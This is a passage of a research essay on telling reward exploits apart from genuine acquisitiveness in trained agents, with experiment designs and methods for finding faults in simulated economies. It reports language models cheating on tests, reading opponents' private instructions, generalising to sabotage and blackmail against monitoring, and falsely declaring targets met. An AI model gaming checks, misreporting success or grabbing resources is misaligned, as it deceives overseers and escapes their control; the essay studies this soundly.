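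If honest holdings always lie between 0 and 100 coins, researchers can calculate how much the missing runs might matter. The remaining long-horizon runs average 32 coins and make up 40% of their group, so the group's honest average lies between 0.4 × 32 = 12.8 and 12.8 + 0.6 × 100 = 72.8. For the short-horizon group, the same calculation gives 38 to 43. The long-horizon average could therefore be anywhere from 30 coins lower to 35 coins higher than the short-horizon average, so without further assumptions the data do not show which is higher.

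A similar problem may affect the hack-free win rate, a score that Roth and colleagues use for language models. They planted exploits in 21 text games, so that the program could detect each use with certainty, and measured how often a model won the games in which it did not cheat. In a separate experiment with three puzzles, most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder, so the games without cheating may be easier than average.

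Cheating mostly in hard games can raise a model's hack-free win rate, because that rate excludes the games in which the model cheated. Suppose a model playing honestly would win 90% of easy games and 30% of hard ones, or 60% overall if there are equally many of each. If it cheats in 10% of the easy games and 70% of the hard ones, three quarters of the remaining games are easy, and its hack-free win rate is 75%. On the games with a hidden answer file, OpenAI's o3 had a hack-free win rate of 74% and GPT-5.4 had one of 60%. But o3 cheated at least once in 29.1% of its three-game series, while GPT-5.4 never did. Some of o3's apparent advantage could come from excluding the games in which it cheated.

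### How free supply can hide a hoarder

A fault can also make an acquisitive agent look modest. If the agent had found the exploit in 95% of runs in both groups, the two-horizon experiment would have produced means of 952.0 and 952.3 coins. The 6-coin difference between the groups in runs without the exploit would have shrunk to 0.3 overall, because nearly every purse would have been full regardless of how acquisitive the agent was.

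Hoarding can disappear even when storage has no limit. Suppose one agent gathers wood only when it needs some, while another keeps 50 logs in reserve although its task never requires more than ten. A fault then makes a pile of logs beside their houses refill whenever anyone takes from it. If the second agent stockpiles only when wood looks scarce, it will stop keeping a reserve. Both agents will then hold almost no wood, so counting their holdings won't distinguish them. In a market without the fault, the second agent would hoard again.

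The fault may also prevent a habit from forming. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where keys were scarce and each one opened another chest, and the agents learned to collect keys. If a bug had kept them supplied with keys, picking up more would not have increased their reward, and they might never have formed the habit.

If the fault only hides the habit, researchers are wrong about the agent they tested. If it prevented the habit from forming, they are right about that agent but wrong about what the same training would produce in the economy they meant to build.

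### Whether exploitation is evidence about the agent

One could object that the exploit is part of the answer, though the discussion so far has treated it as noise. Training made the long-horizon agents find and use the fault far more often. Real markets and computer systems have faults too, so someone deciding whether to deploy such an agent would want to know about this tendency.

The objection becomes more serious if learning to exploit one environment changes how an agent behaves in others, as experiments with language models suggest it can. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the effect with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers. The model's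 instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run.

Models learned to cheat in some of the training runs but not in others. Jose and Stastny tested the models in scenarios unrelated to programming and combined the results into a misalignment score. The score rose only in the runs where models learned to cheat, at about the time the cheating began. In a control experiment, they trained models on a version of the problems without the loopholes, and these models also scored lower than those that had learned to cheat.

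One scenario comes close to testing a motive for gain. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand the AI trading program, giving the AI more money and influence, if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate the evidence. Doing so would mean harming someone to gain resources, which is much stronger evidence of acquisitiveness than using a free source of coins. But this scenario provides only one of the ten scores that Jose and Stastny average. Another covers blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and the other eight come from an automated audit for various kinds of misconduct. A rise in the average therefore does not show that the models became more interested in gain.

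Other results from the same study show that models that cheat equally often can differ greatly in how misaligned they are. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny also first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating favourably. This model approved of cheating when asked, yet after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents. Both groups cheated in almost every case by the end of training, so the rate of cheating could not have revealed the difference.

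The benefit of permissive instructions is not settled, since Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found none in the models they tested. The comparison between models with and without the documents does not depend on that benefit.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to agents trained from scratch in a simulated economy. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread of misconduct to a link between cheating and bad behaviour that the language model had before this training. A network trained only on wood, stone and coins has no such link. The NetHack agents that killed monsters on the early levels to raise their scores "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", according to Dharna and colleagues. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating on arithmetic puzzles, likewise treats reward hacking as a product of incentives and a badly chosen measure, and distinguishes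 it from scheming, which requires a deliberate aim to deceive.

Language models sometimes exploit an environment knowingly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models trained on coding tasks began to reason about exploits before they used them regularly, and the strength of this reasoning predicted how much they would cheat later. The study also found that it correlated with misalignment outside coding across stages of training, but this doesn't establish the cause. Roth and colleagues give examples of models that acknowledged the rules of a game and then reasoned their way to breaking them.

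A model can know that a shortcut breaks the rules without wanting more resources. In Thaman's study, models that displayed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, and most of the examples he quotes are about saving effort. One model planned to change a setting so that a program would seem faster, and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". An agent that wants to finish its task with as little work as possible would take such a shortcut and then have no reason to keep collecting resources. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model, but these examples are not evidence of a desire for wealth.

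A high rate of exploitation in one environment also doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. In the games that Roth and colleagues adapted, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of series but tampered with them in only 5.7%, although both files were in the same folder. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found that even the ranking of models can reverse. They trained 11 language models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things, and measured how much more the models encouraged these users than the others. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general-purpose assistant asked for advice (+0.81).

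If the setting can reverse the ranking, exploitation in a single economy is a finding about that economy. It is weak evidence of a lasting trait, and even weaker evidence of a trait specific to resources. In the two-horizon experiment, researchers could report that a longer horizon raised the rate of exploitation from 5% to 60%, but not that it made the agents more acquisitive, because all of them might have stopped as soon as collecting coins took any effort.

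## Experiments that separate exploits from acquisitiveness

An agent that exploits a market bug can end a run with the same holdings as one that gathers coins for their own sake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the environment in a way that should affect the two agents' behavior differently. Economists have run such tests on pricing algorithms for several years, and their disagreements over the results show what can go wrong.

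### A precedent from pricing algorithms

In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued that pricing algorithms may learn to collude without explicitly communicating. That year they also published simulations in which competing firms set prices by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price and updates it as profits come in. Prices in these simulations settled above the competitive level.

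Suppose two firms each earn 5 coins a period at a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 8 for one period, but if the rival responds by cutting its own price, both earn 2 a period until they raise prices again. At a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting is unprofitable if the price war lasts at least two periods, so a firm that expects this response has good reason to keep its price high. If the rival would not respond, a firm keeps its price high only because it has not discovered that undercutting is more profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) follows the usual terminology in calling collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain it and spurious when the algorithms have merely failed to find the profitable price cut.

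The price alone cannot show which kind of collusion has occurred, so Calvano's group forced one algorithm to cut its price and watched how the other responded. According to *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), the rival cut its price too, and both prices then rose gradually to their old level. This looks like a punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

*Beyond Human Intervention* also describes the opposite experiment, which forces one algorithm to raise its price. The rival again lowered its price, although it had nothing to punish and could have won customers by keeping its price the same. The algorithms may therefore simply return to their usual price after any shock. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Epivent and Lambin found in 2024 that algorithms punish price rises as well as cuts, even when they have settled below the competitive price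 and have no collusion to protect.

Other critics changed how the algorithms learn. An algorithm with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival, but it can still arrive at high prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) discusses an experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices fell to the low level when the algorithms updated their estimates for all prices together, but stayed high when they updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged. In the second case, an algorithm's estimate for the high price comes only from periods when its rival also charged a high price. That estimate stays too favorable during a price war, so the algorithm returns to the high price.

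Collusion can also depend on the training partner. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which pricing algorithms stopped colluding and priced competitively when they met opponents they had not trained with.

Calvano's group replied that Asker and colleagues had used algorithms that explore mechanically. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) maintain that algorithms that update one price at a time do learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly. The amount of exploration matters too, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a study in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough did not collude at all. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that high prices sometimes arise even where the market's design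 makes collusion impossible, and examine how exploration affects whether genuine or spurious collusion emerges.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) supports the case for genuine collusion. In some runs, algorithms more advanced than Q-learning settled on collusive strategies that were best responses to each other. Neither firm could have gained by switching strategies, so a failure to discover undercutting does not explain those runs.

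*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a different reply, that high prices harm consumers whatever policy produces them. This argument works well for a regulator who wants lower prices, but it helps less in a study of acquisitiveness, where researchers need to know what an agent has learned in order to predict how it will behave in other environments.

A memoryless algorithm is an especially useful control because it can accumulate wealth through the exploit without being capable of acquisitiveness. A study of accumulation could include a short script that places an empty order whenever the faulty market pays for one and otherwise does nothing. If this script scores as acquisitive on a measure, the measure is detecting the market's fault.

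### Removing the fault

In the made-up economy of the previous section, each agent needs 30 coins for a fee, a fault pays 10 coins for every empty order, and a purse holds up to 1,000 coins. The simplest test is to freeze the trained policy and run it in a patched market that pays nothing for empty orders. An agent that had only learned the exploit should finish with about 40 coins or fewer, where honest agents finish with about 40, while an acquisitive agent should keep accumulating coins through honest trade.

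A low total can also come from a lack of skill. An agent that relied on empty orders may never have learned to sell wood, so it could end up poor in the patched market however strongly it tends to hoard. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish incompetence from the competent pursuit of another goal, by comparing how probable an agent's path would be under some goal and under fixed reactions to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. They caution that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. A trading economy would need a rougher check, such as whether the agent can earn the 30 coins without the exploit when it has to.

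The agent may also keep placing empty orders that no longer earn coins. A craving for coins could explain this, but so could a learned habit of repeating the action.

Researchers might instead look for a preference in the critic, a second network that many training methods use to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, but high estimates for states with large purses would not establish that the policy seeks them. The policy's actions can differ from what the critic's estimates favor. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which they always put the rewarded coin by a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they then let the agent pass through the wall, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, but the agent kept running right and went through it in all 114 cases.

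Retraining from the start in the patched market shows what the training method produces without the exploit. In the two-horizon example, the difference between long-horizon and short-horizon agents would fall from about 530 coins to 6. The original agents might still be acquisitive, because using the exploit might have taught them a wider habit of collecting coins. Researchers can test this by freezing the original and retrained policies and running both in the patched market. If the policies trained with the fault gather more coins than those trained without it, learning the exploit probably changed more than their use of empty orders.

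The patch also changes how much money is in the economy, which may affect prices and what agents learn about saving. A third market, also without the fault, could hand out as much money as the fault creates, but at fixed times and whatever the agents do. Any difference between the faulty market and this one would then have to come from how the agents obtained the money.

The nearest published example of a comparison with a patched environment is *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asks language models to design a drone by setting the strength of seven parts. A model can test up to 200 drones before it submits a final design, and its score is the percentage of drones that survive when the program tries that design on a fleet of 1,000. Each of the 14 scenarios has a hidden trap. In some, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most survivors have damaged antennas,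 which leads an unwary designer to strengthen the antenna.

The environment accidentally sent the models the scenario's internal name. One model read the name "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" and inferred that conditions would change between the trials and the final test. Across 13 models, 20% to 62% of final reports repeated the name. In those trials, survival was 9 to 28 percentage points higher than in the patched environment, and 18.5 points higher on average.

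This gain is an uncertain estimate of the name's effect because the comparison includes only trials where the model repeated the name, which may have been easier or better run. GLM-5.1's survival rose from 66% to 94%, above the 78–85% that Chen and colleagues calculate for the best possible designs, so something other than a better design may have contributed. A cleaner estimate would compare all trials in the leaky environment with all trials in the patched one. If the name appeared in 40% of reports, added 18.5 points in those trials and made no difference in the rest, the overall average would rise by 7.4 points. The leak also supplied information rather than resources, so it can't show whether the models would have accumulated anything.

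### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can patch only the faults they know about. If they plant a fault themselves, they can record every use of it, and if they plant two, they can test what attracts the agent.

Suppose agents have trained in the patched market and learned that coins pay the fee. The researchers then pay the fee for them, so that further coins have no use, and add two faulty buttons. Both buttons give a point of reward, but one also gives 10 coins. An agent interested only in reward has no reason to prefer either button, whereas an acquisitive agent should favour the one that gives coins. Continued training would not systematically remove this preference, because both buttons give the same reward.

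An agent may stick with the button it found first, so the buttons must be equally easy to find, and the researchers should swap their positions in half of the training runs. They must also prevent extra coins from earning reward later. Otherwise, the coin button would be the better choice even for an agent that does not value coins for their own sake.

Roth and colleagues planted faults in text games, but did not use a pair of this kind. A software wrapper between the language model and each game gives the model a simulated file system as well as the ordinary moves, and records whether the model uses any of four planted shortcuts. The solo games have a hidden file containing the answer, a bug in the game's code, or both. In Wordle, for example, the bug fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In the two-player games, the model can read its opponent's private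 instructions or write text that the program shows the opponent every turn.

Each model played five series of three games in every environment. The table gives the percentage of series in which the model used the planted shortcut at least once.

| Model | Hidden answer | Bug | Reading instructions | Writing to opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
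| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
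| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |

Only five games have a planted bug, so each figure in that column is based on about 25 series, and one series can change it by four percentage points. The differences between types of shortcut are larger. On average, models used the bugs in 34.8% of series but wrote to their opponents in only 3.8%.

Whether a model uses an exploit also depends on how easy it is to find. In a separate Wordle experiment, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the answer file when the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to find it. If a study of acquisitiveness made the button that pays coins slightly harder to find than the other button, this effect could reverse the result.

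Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, and that their method assumes the original game has no bugs. None of the four shortcuts gives the model a stock of resources it can keep. The closest case is a game about dividing two dollars, where Gemini 3.1 Pro read its opponent's instructions, learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents, and proposed to keep $1.50. But its prompt told it to win, so an obedient model with no particular interest in money could do the same.

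### Gathering after the need is met

In the patched market, researchers can pay an agent's fee at the start and see whether it keeps gathering coins. An agent that gathered coins only to pay the fee should stop, while an acquisitive one should continue. The agent must be able to see that the fee is paid and that no other will follow; otherwise, gathering extra coins is a sensible precaution. Language models may also misjudge whether they have met a target. In 39 CausalGame sessions, the model declared a design successful when its survival rate was clearly below the target, in some cases about 50% instead of the required 75%.

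In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, agents collected surplus keys, which shows that an agent can learn to gather more than it needs. The result does not show how much reward an agent would give up for the surplus, because collecting it sacrificed little. Training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour on the way to a chest reduces the value of opening it by only about 5%.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but note that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour equally well. They suggest that keys may have been an easier goal to learn because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. Keys were also always scarce in training, so the agent never encountered useless ones.

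*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has since tested how much experience agents need to stop collecting surplus keys, by varying the share of training mazes that had more keys than chests. With standard training, agents kept overcollecting until such mazes made up about 10% of training mazes. Another method looks for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result and trains on those more often. It could succeed with a smaller share if it had accurate estimates of the shortfall. When it had to estimate the best result from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests mazes.

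The habit thus seems to depend on the agent rarely or never having had more than it could use, so the conclusion is limited to such agents. The habit could still be harmful, because an agent in an economy where money is always useful would lack the same experience.

The forced price rise suggests that researchers should also test an agent both by taking coins away and by giving it extra ones. An agent that had learned to keep a stock of, say, 46 coins would gather replacements if it lost 20, and so seem acquisitive. If it were given 20 instead, it would stop gathering until its stock fell back to 46, while an acquisitive agent would carry on.

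### Charging for the surplus and changing the good

Researchers can rule out a surplus that comes from indifference by deducting some reward for each coin an agent gathers after paying its fee, and varying the size of this penalty. An agent indifferent to extra coins should gather none, however small the penalty. An acquisitive agent should still gather some, but fewer as the penalty grows. If an agent gathers the same number at every penalty level, it may be acting from habit or failing to register the penalty.

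A frozen policy trained without prices may ignore them. But training it with a charge on surplus coins would penalize the behaviour under study and might remove it. Researchers can instead vary the prices of goods the agent needs during training, check that it learns to choose the cheaper ones, and charge for coins it does not need only in the final test. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents missed apples because they gathered surplus shields. A researcher who controlled how many apples each surplus shield lost them could measure how large a loss the agents would accept to keep gathering.

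Researchers can test whether an agent's habit of accumulating a surplus is specific to coins by introducing a new good that pays the fee equally well. If the agent gathers only as much of the new good as the fee requires, the habit is probably specific to coins. A surplus of several new goods would be much better evidence of a general tendency.

The new good must not look like the old one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An agent that had learned to collect yellow coins might likewise collect yellow shells without being generally interested in useful goods. The name of a good can influence a language model in the same way, so an invented word is safer than "gold".

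An agent may also ignore a new good because it does not know what the good is for. A short period of further training can teach it, provided that the agent needs every unit it can get during that period. Researchers then raise the supply above the need and count the surplus the agent collects. The new good now has the same history as the keys in the maze experiment, so researchers should give the same further training to agents originally trained with short and long horizons and compare the two groups.

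### A combined design

This hypothetical experiment combines these tests to find out whether a long horizon makes agents acquisitive. The researchers train agents with a short or long horizon in either the faulty market or the patched one. Each of the four groups has 20 training runs that start from different random network weights. The researchers then freeze all 80 policies and test them in the patched market with the fee unpaid, with the fee paid, with a price on surplus coins and with a new good. Finally, they copy the 40 policies trained in the patched market and continue training the copies with the two planted buttons.

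| Test | Exploit only | Habit of collecting coins | General acquisitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy in patched market | About 40 coins or fewer | More than 40 coins | More than 40 coins |
| Retraining in patched market | Horizon makes no difference | Long-horizon agents may hold more | Long-horizon agents hold more |
| Two planted buttons | No consistent preference | Favours the one that pays coins | Favours the one that pays coins |
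| Fee already paid | Stops gathering | Continues | Continues |
| Price on surplus coins | Buys none | May ignore the price | Buys, but less as the price rises |
| New good | No surplus | No surplus | Surplus |

If the long-horizon agents from the patched market hold 6 more coins than the short-horizon ones, but the difference disappears once the fee is paid, the extra coins were probably a precaution. If the agents continue to gather coins but keep no surplus of the new good, a habit specific to coins is the better explanation. The case for acquisitiveness would be strong if the long-horizon agents also paid for coins they did not need and stockpiled the new good. Such agents might still use the fault whenever they could, since an agent can be acquisitive and also exploit faults.

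The analysis should include every run, because leaving out those that exploited the fault can reverse the comparison. Before training, the researchers should also write down their predictions and the size of surplus they would count as meaningful.

The sample size is the number of independent training runs. Suppose the researchers train 20 long-horizon policies in the faulty market and test each one there for 100 episodes. A policy that learned the exploit ends almost every episode with 1,000 coins, and one that did not ends with about 46. If 60% of the policies learned it, the standard deviation across runs is about 467 coins, and the standard error of the mean is 467/√20, or about 104. Treating the 2,000 episodes as independent gives 467/√2,000, or about 10, which makes the result look ten times more precise than it is, because more episodes from the same policy mostly repeat the same result.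 The four agents in one market do not count as four runs either, since they affect one another's income.

The same caution applies to the 89% figure for the choice between the line and the gem. It comes from 102 trials, which are enough to measure the trained agent's behaviour reliably but say little about what another training run would produce. Langosco and colleagues address that question more directly when they state that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple training runs.

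Each run with the planted buttons contributes one result, whether its agent used the coin button more often than the other. If agents have no preference, each button should be used more in about half the runs. By chance, one button or the other would be used more in at least 15 of 20 runs only about 4% of the time.

The number of runs needed for the other tests depends on how much honest agents' holdings vary across runs in the patched market. If the standard deviation is 6 coins, about 16 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 coins at the usual 5% significance level, so 20 runs per group leave a small margin. If the standard deviation is 12 coins, each group needs about 63 runs. Researchers could estimate this spread with a small pilot study in the patched market before the full experiment.

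## Checking an environment before training

The experiments in the previous section need a patched market, so researchers have to look for faults before training. They can run the simulator on random actions, analyse its rules or let agents search for exploits. Each approach misses some faults that another would find.

### Testing the ledger with random actions

Under the ledger invariant, a resource's total stock should change only through declared production and consumption. Programmers can test this by writing a second program that uses the designers' declarations to calculate how much of each resource should exist after every action, then comparing the result with the simulator's total. The second program should not reuse the market's code or read its log, because it would then repeat the market's errors.

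In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, rather than the correct output for one chosen input, and software generates thousands of random inputs to try to break the rule. For an economic environment, each input is a sequence of actions by the agents, and the rules are that the ledger balances after every action and that no holding falls below zero. When a sequence breaks a rule, the software looks for a shorter one that also breaks it. A failure that first appeared after 300 actions might be reduced to three: one agent offers a log for sale, another accepts, and the first cancels the offer before the market has completed the sale.

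The random actions should include extreme cases, such as negative or enormous quantities, agents that trade with themselves, and episodes that end halfway through a sale. Ordinary play seldom produces these conditions, but players of online games have created them on purpose, as when someone crashed RuneScape's game worlds to duplicate items.

Random tests, like random play early in training, seldom complete a specific long sequence of actions. With 50 equally likely actions, a million random steps have only about a 0.3% chance of including a particular sequence of five. Testers can improve the odds by starting from saved states in which agents already own goods. *Model Checking in multiplayer games development* (2017) points out, however, that testing covers only some of the ways a program can run, so it cannot guarantee that no errors remain.

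The comparison also needs a tolerance, because computers store many fractions inexactly and a strict test would fail over billionths of a coin. But too large a tolerance hides real faults. A tester who knew that the sawmill's market rounds to whole coins might allow an error of up to one coin per order. The market overpays by 0.8 coins for a single plank, so every such sale would pass. After 100 sales, the total would be 80 coins too high, and a limit on the accumulated error would reveal the fault.

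Xiaomi used a related check in office-style environments for training its language model MiMo-V2.6. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the tests check for the result the task requires and for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. A simulated economy needs the same kind of check, because a sale can deliver the right goods to the buyer without removing them from the seller's inventory.

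### Searching the rules for loops

A ledger test compares the program with its declared rules, so it cannot find a mistake in the rules themselves. Suppose the sawmill's designers had declared a price of 2 coins per plank, forgetting that a 5-coin log makes four planks. The program would follow the rules and the ledger would balance, but each trip would return 1.6 times the coins spent.

A loop is profitable if its exchange rates multiply to more than one. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes profitable loops easier for a computer to find. Each exchange gets the weight

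w = −ln(rate)

where the rate is the number of units received for each unit given up. The weights around a profitable loop add up to a negative number.

| Exchange | Rate with the fault | Weight | Intended rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins to logs | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Logs to planks | 4 | −1.39 | 4 | −1.39 |
| Planks to coins | 2 | −0.69 | 1.2 | −0.18 |
| Whole loop | 1.6 | −0.47 | 0.96 | +0.04 |

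The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network, can detect a negative loop without listing every possible loop. It keeps a number d for each good, starting at zero, and goes through the list of exchanges repeatedly. For an exchange from good i to good j with weight w, it lowers d_j to d_i + w if that sum is smaller than d_j. If there are n goods and no profitable loop, the numbers stop changing after at most n − 1 passes. If any number still falls on the next pass, a profitable loop exists and can be found by tracing back through the exchanges that caused the latest changes.

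At the sawmill's intended prices, the first pass lowers the number for planks to −1.39 and the number for coins to −1.57, and the second pass changes nothing. With the rounding fault, every pass after the first lowers all three numbers by 0.47, however many passes are run.

If the algorithm stops, its numbers also give each good a value, and these values rule out a profitable loop. Raising e to the power of each number and scaling the results so that a coin is worth 1 gives 4.8 for a log and 1.2 for a plank.

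The search can find only loops made up of exchanges on its list. An order for four planks pays 5 coins, or 1.25 per plank, and at this rate the weights add up to exactly zero. The search would miss the fault if the list included only four-plank orders, so each order size needs its own entry. The search also treats prices as fixed, so it can flag a loop that would soon stop being profitable because the agent's own trades move the prices.

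### Recipes with several ingredients

Bellman-Ford needs exchanges that turn a single good into another, but many recipes combine ingredients. Suppose two planks and a stone make a hammer, and breaking up the hammer returns three planks. A search that ignored the stone would find that two planks become three. At the intended price of 1.2 coins per plank, the agent gains only if a stone costs less than 1.2 coins.

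To handle such recipes, let a_gk be the net change in good g when an agent carries out activity k once, and let x_k be the number of times it does so. The rules contain an unlimited gain if some choice of non-negative x_k satisfies

Σ_k a_gk x_k ≥ 0 for every good g

with a result above zero for at least one good. In other words, the agent can combine activities so that it uses up nothing overall and ends with more of something. In the faulty sawmill, it buys one log, mills it and makes four separate sales. The change in logs is 1 − 1 = 0, in planks 4 − 4 = 0 and in coins −5 + 8 = 3.

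Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity within linear limits, can find such a combination or show that none exists. The computer maximises the total net output of all goods while keeping each good's net output at or above zero. It also keeps the sum of the x_k at or below 1, because otherwise it could scale up any gain forever. A maximum above zero means the rules contain a gain. For the sawmill, the answer is 1/6 of a purchase, 1/6 of a milling and 2/3 of a sale, and multiplying these by six gives the whole loop.

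As with simple exchanges, a matching test uses values. The rules prevent unlimited gain if and only if every good can be given a positive value such that no activity increases total value. If a stone costs 2 coins, valuing a hammer at 4 coins works, because making one uses up goods worth 4.4 coins and breaking it up returns goods worth 3.6. If a stone costs 1 coin, no such values exist. Three planks could be worth no more than two planks and a stone, so a plank could be worth at most 1 coin, but it sells for 1.2.

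Computer scientists use the same calculation to analyse Petri nets, which are diagrams of systems that consume and produce things. Here, each place in the diagram holds tokens that represent units of one good, and each transition represents a recipe that consumes and produces tokens. A net is unbounded if the tokens in some place can increase without limit. If the linear program finds a gain, an agent with a large enough starting stock can repeat the recipes that produce it forever, so the net is unbounded from that stock. If suitable values for the goods exist, the total value of the stock can never rise, so the net is bounded for any finite starting stock.

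The calculation does not show whether an agent can get the items needed to start a loop. For example, a loop that needs a crown is harmless if the game contains no crowns and no way to make one.

Game designers have used related methods. Machinations, the diagram tool that Stephens and Exton used to plan their economy, began as "Petri-net inspired" software, according to Game Design Tools' *Machinations*. In *Micro-Machinations*, Klint and van Rozen (2013) turned the diagrams into a formal language and analysed game economies with the model checker Spin, which explores the states a model can reach. Yessad, Mounier and colleagues (2014) developed a Petri-net method for checking designs of multiplayer learning games, because playtests often miss design errors.

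### Labour, time and regrowth

If a rule for gathering listed only its output, one log, the linear program would report an unlimited gain in any economy with trees, because the rule leaves out the labour and the tree used to produce the log. The calculation would be correct but useless, since the designers intended trees to supply wood. Economists avoid this problem by counting such inputs as limited resources. Tjalling Koopmans, for instance, analysed efficient production with fixed quantities of labour, land services and other inputs.

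Counting labour can also hide a real fault. If every trade takes a step of the agent's time, the sawmill loop yields three coins but uses several steps. Its net output of time is negative, so it no longer meets the definition of an unlimited gain.

Researchers can deal with this by running the calculation twice. First, they leave out gathering, paid building and other intended sources of wealth, and treat trading and crafting as free of labour. Any gain is then suspicious unless the designers meant trade or crafting alone to create wealth. Then they include every activity, fix the supply of labour and trees for one episode, and calculate the most an agent could produce. If that maximum exceeds what the designers intended, some activity pays too much.

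Regrowth can make a large difference to the maximum possible harvest. Suppose a map has ten trees, each tree yields one log and takes 500 steps to grow back, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Agents can cut at most 30 logs: ten at the start, ten halfway through and ten at the end. If researchers accounted for limits on labour but not on trees, they would calculate that a single agent could cut 1,000 logs, one per step, and would see nothing wrong with a harvest of several hundred.

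These calculations do not cover the program's code, so they miss coding errors. For example, a bug that lets an agent sell the same log twice would not appear in any recipe. The recipes for EVE Online's reactors could also have passed every test above, because the fault was in code that skipped some of the reactors.

Van Rozen and Dormans (2014), in *Adapting Game Mechanics with Micro-Machinations*, observe that games usually play differently from what their designers intended. Their method embeds the formal rules in the game software, so designers can change the rules and playtest them quickly. Building an economy this way would make mismatches between its rules and code less likely, though there could still be errors elsewhere, such as in the code that saves and reloads the map.

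It is simpler to run each exchange in the program, record what the agent gives and receives, and search those measured rates. The sawmill's declared price of 1.2 coins gives a sum of +0.04 and no warning, whereas its measured price of 2 coins gives −0.47.

### Doing nothing and trading at random

Running very simple policies is an easy way to test an environment because researchers can often predict what they should earn. A model that does nothing in Vending-Bench 2, the vending-machine simulation, starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, so it should have $300 left after 100 days. Any other balance would point to an error in the program or the prediction. Researchers can also repeat each action for a whole episode, which would quickly reveal the empty orders that pay 10 coins in the made-up market from the previous sections.

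Trading at random can reveal faults that need more than one action, but researchers may miss them if they only count coins. Suppose an agent with 100 coins visits the sawmill for 1,000 steps. At each step it tries to buy a log, mill a log, sell a plank or wait, with equal probability. The agent spends coins on logs faster than it earns them, so it finishes with only a few coins with or without the rounding fault.

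The fault becomes obvious when researchers also count the logs and planks, at their intended values of 4.8 and 1.2 coins. Without the fault, the agent buys about 80 logs and loses 0.2 coins of value on each, leaving it with about 84 coins' worth of property. With the fault, it makes about 250 sales and gains 0.8 coins on each, so it finishes with about 275.

The closest published example from a trading economy is by Stephens and Exton, who simulated players with random methods before training their agents. They ran each version of the economy 20 times for 1,000 steps and adjusted its settings so that neither the fighters nor the craftsmen ran out of money. They were checking for poverty rather than the unexplained wealth that would suggest a fault. They also ran the test on the Machinations diagram, so it could not have revealed errors in the program where the agents later trained.

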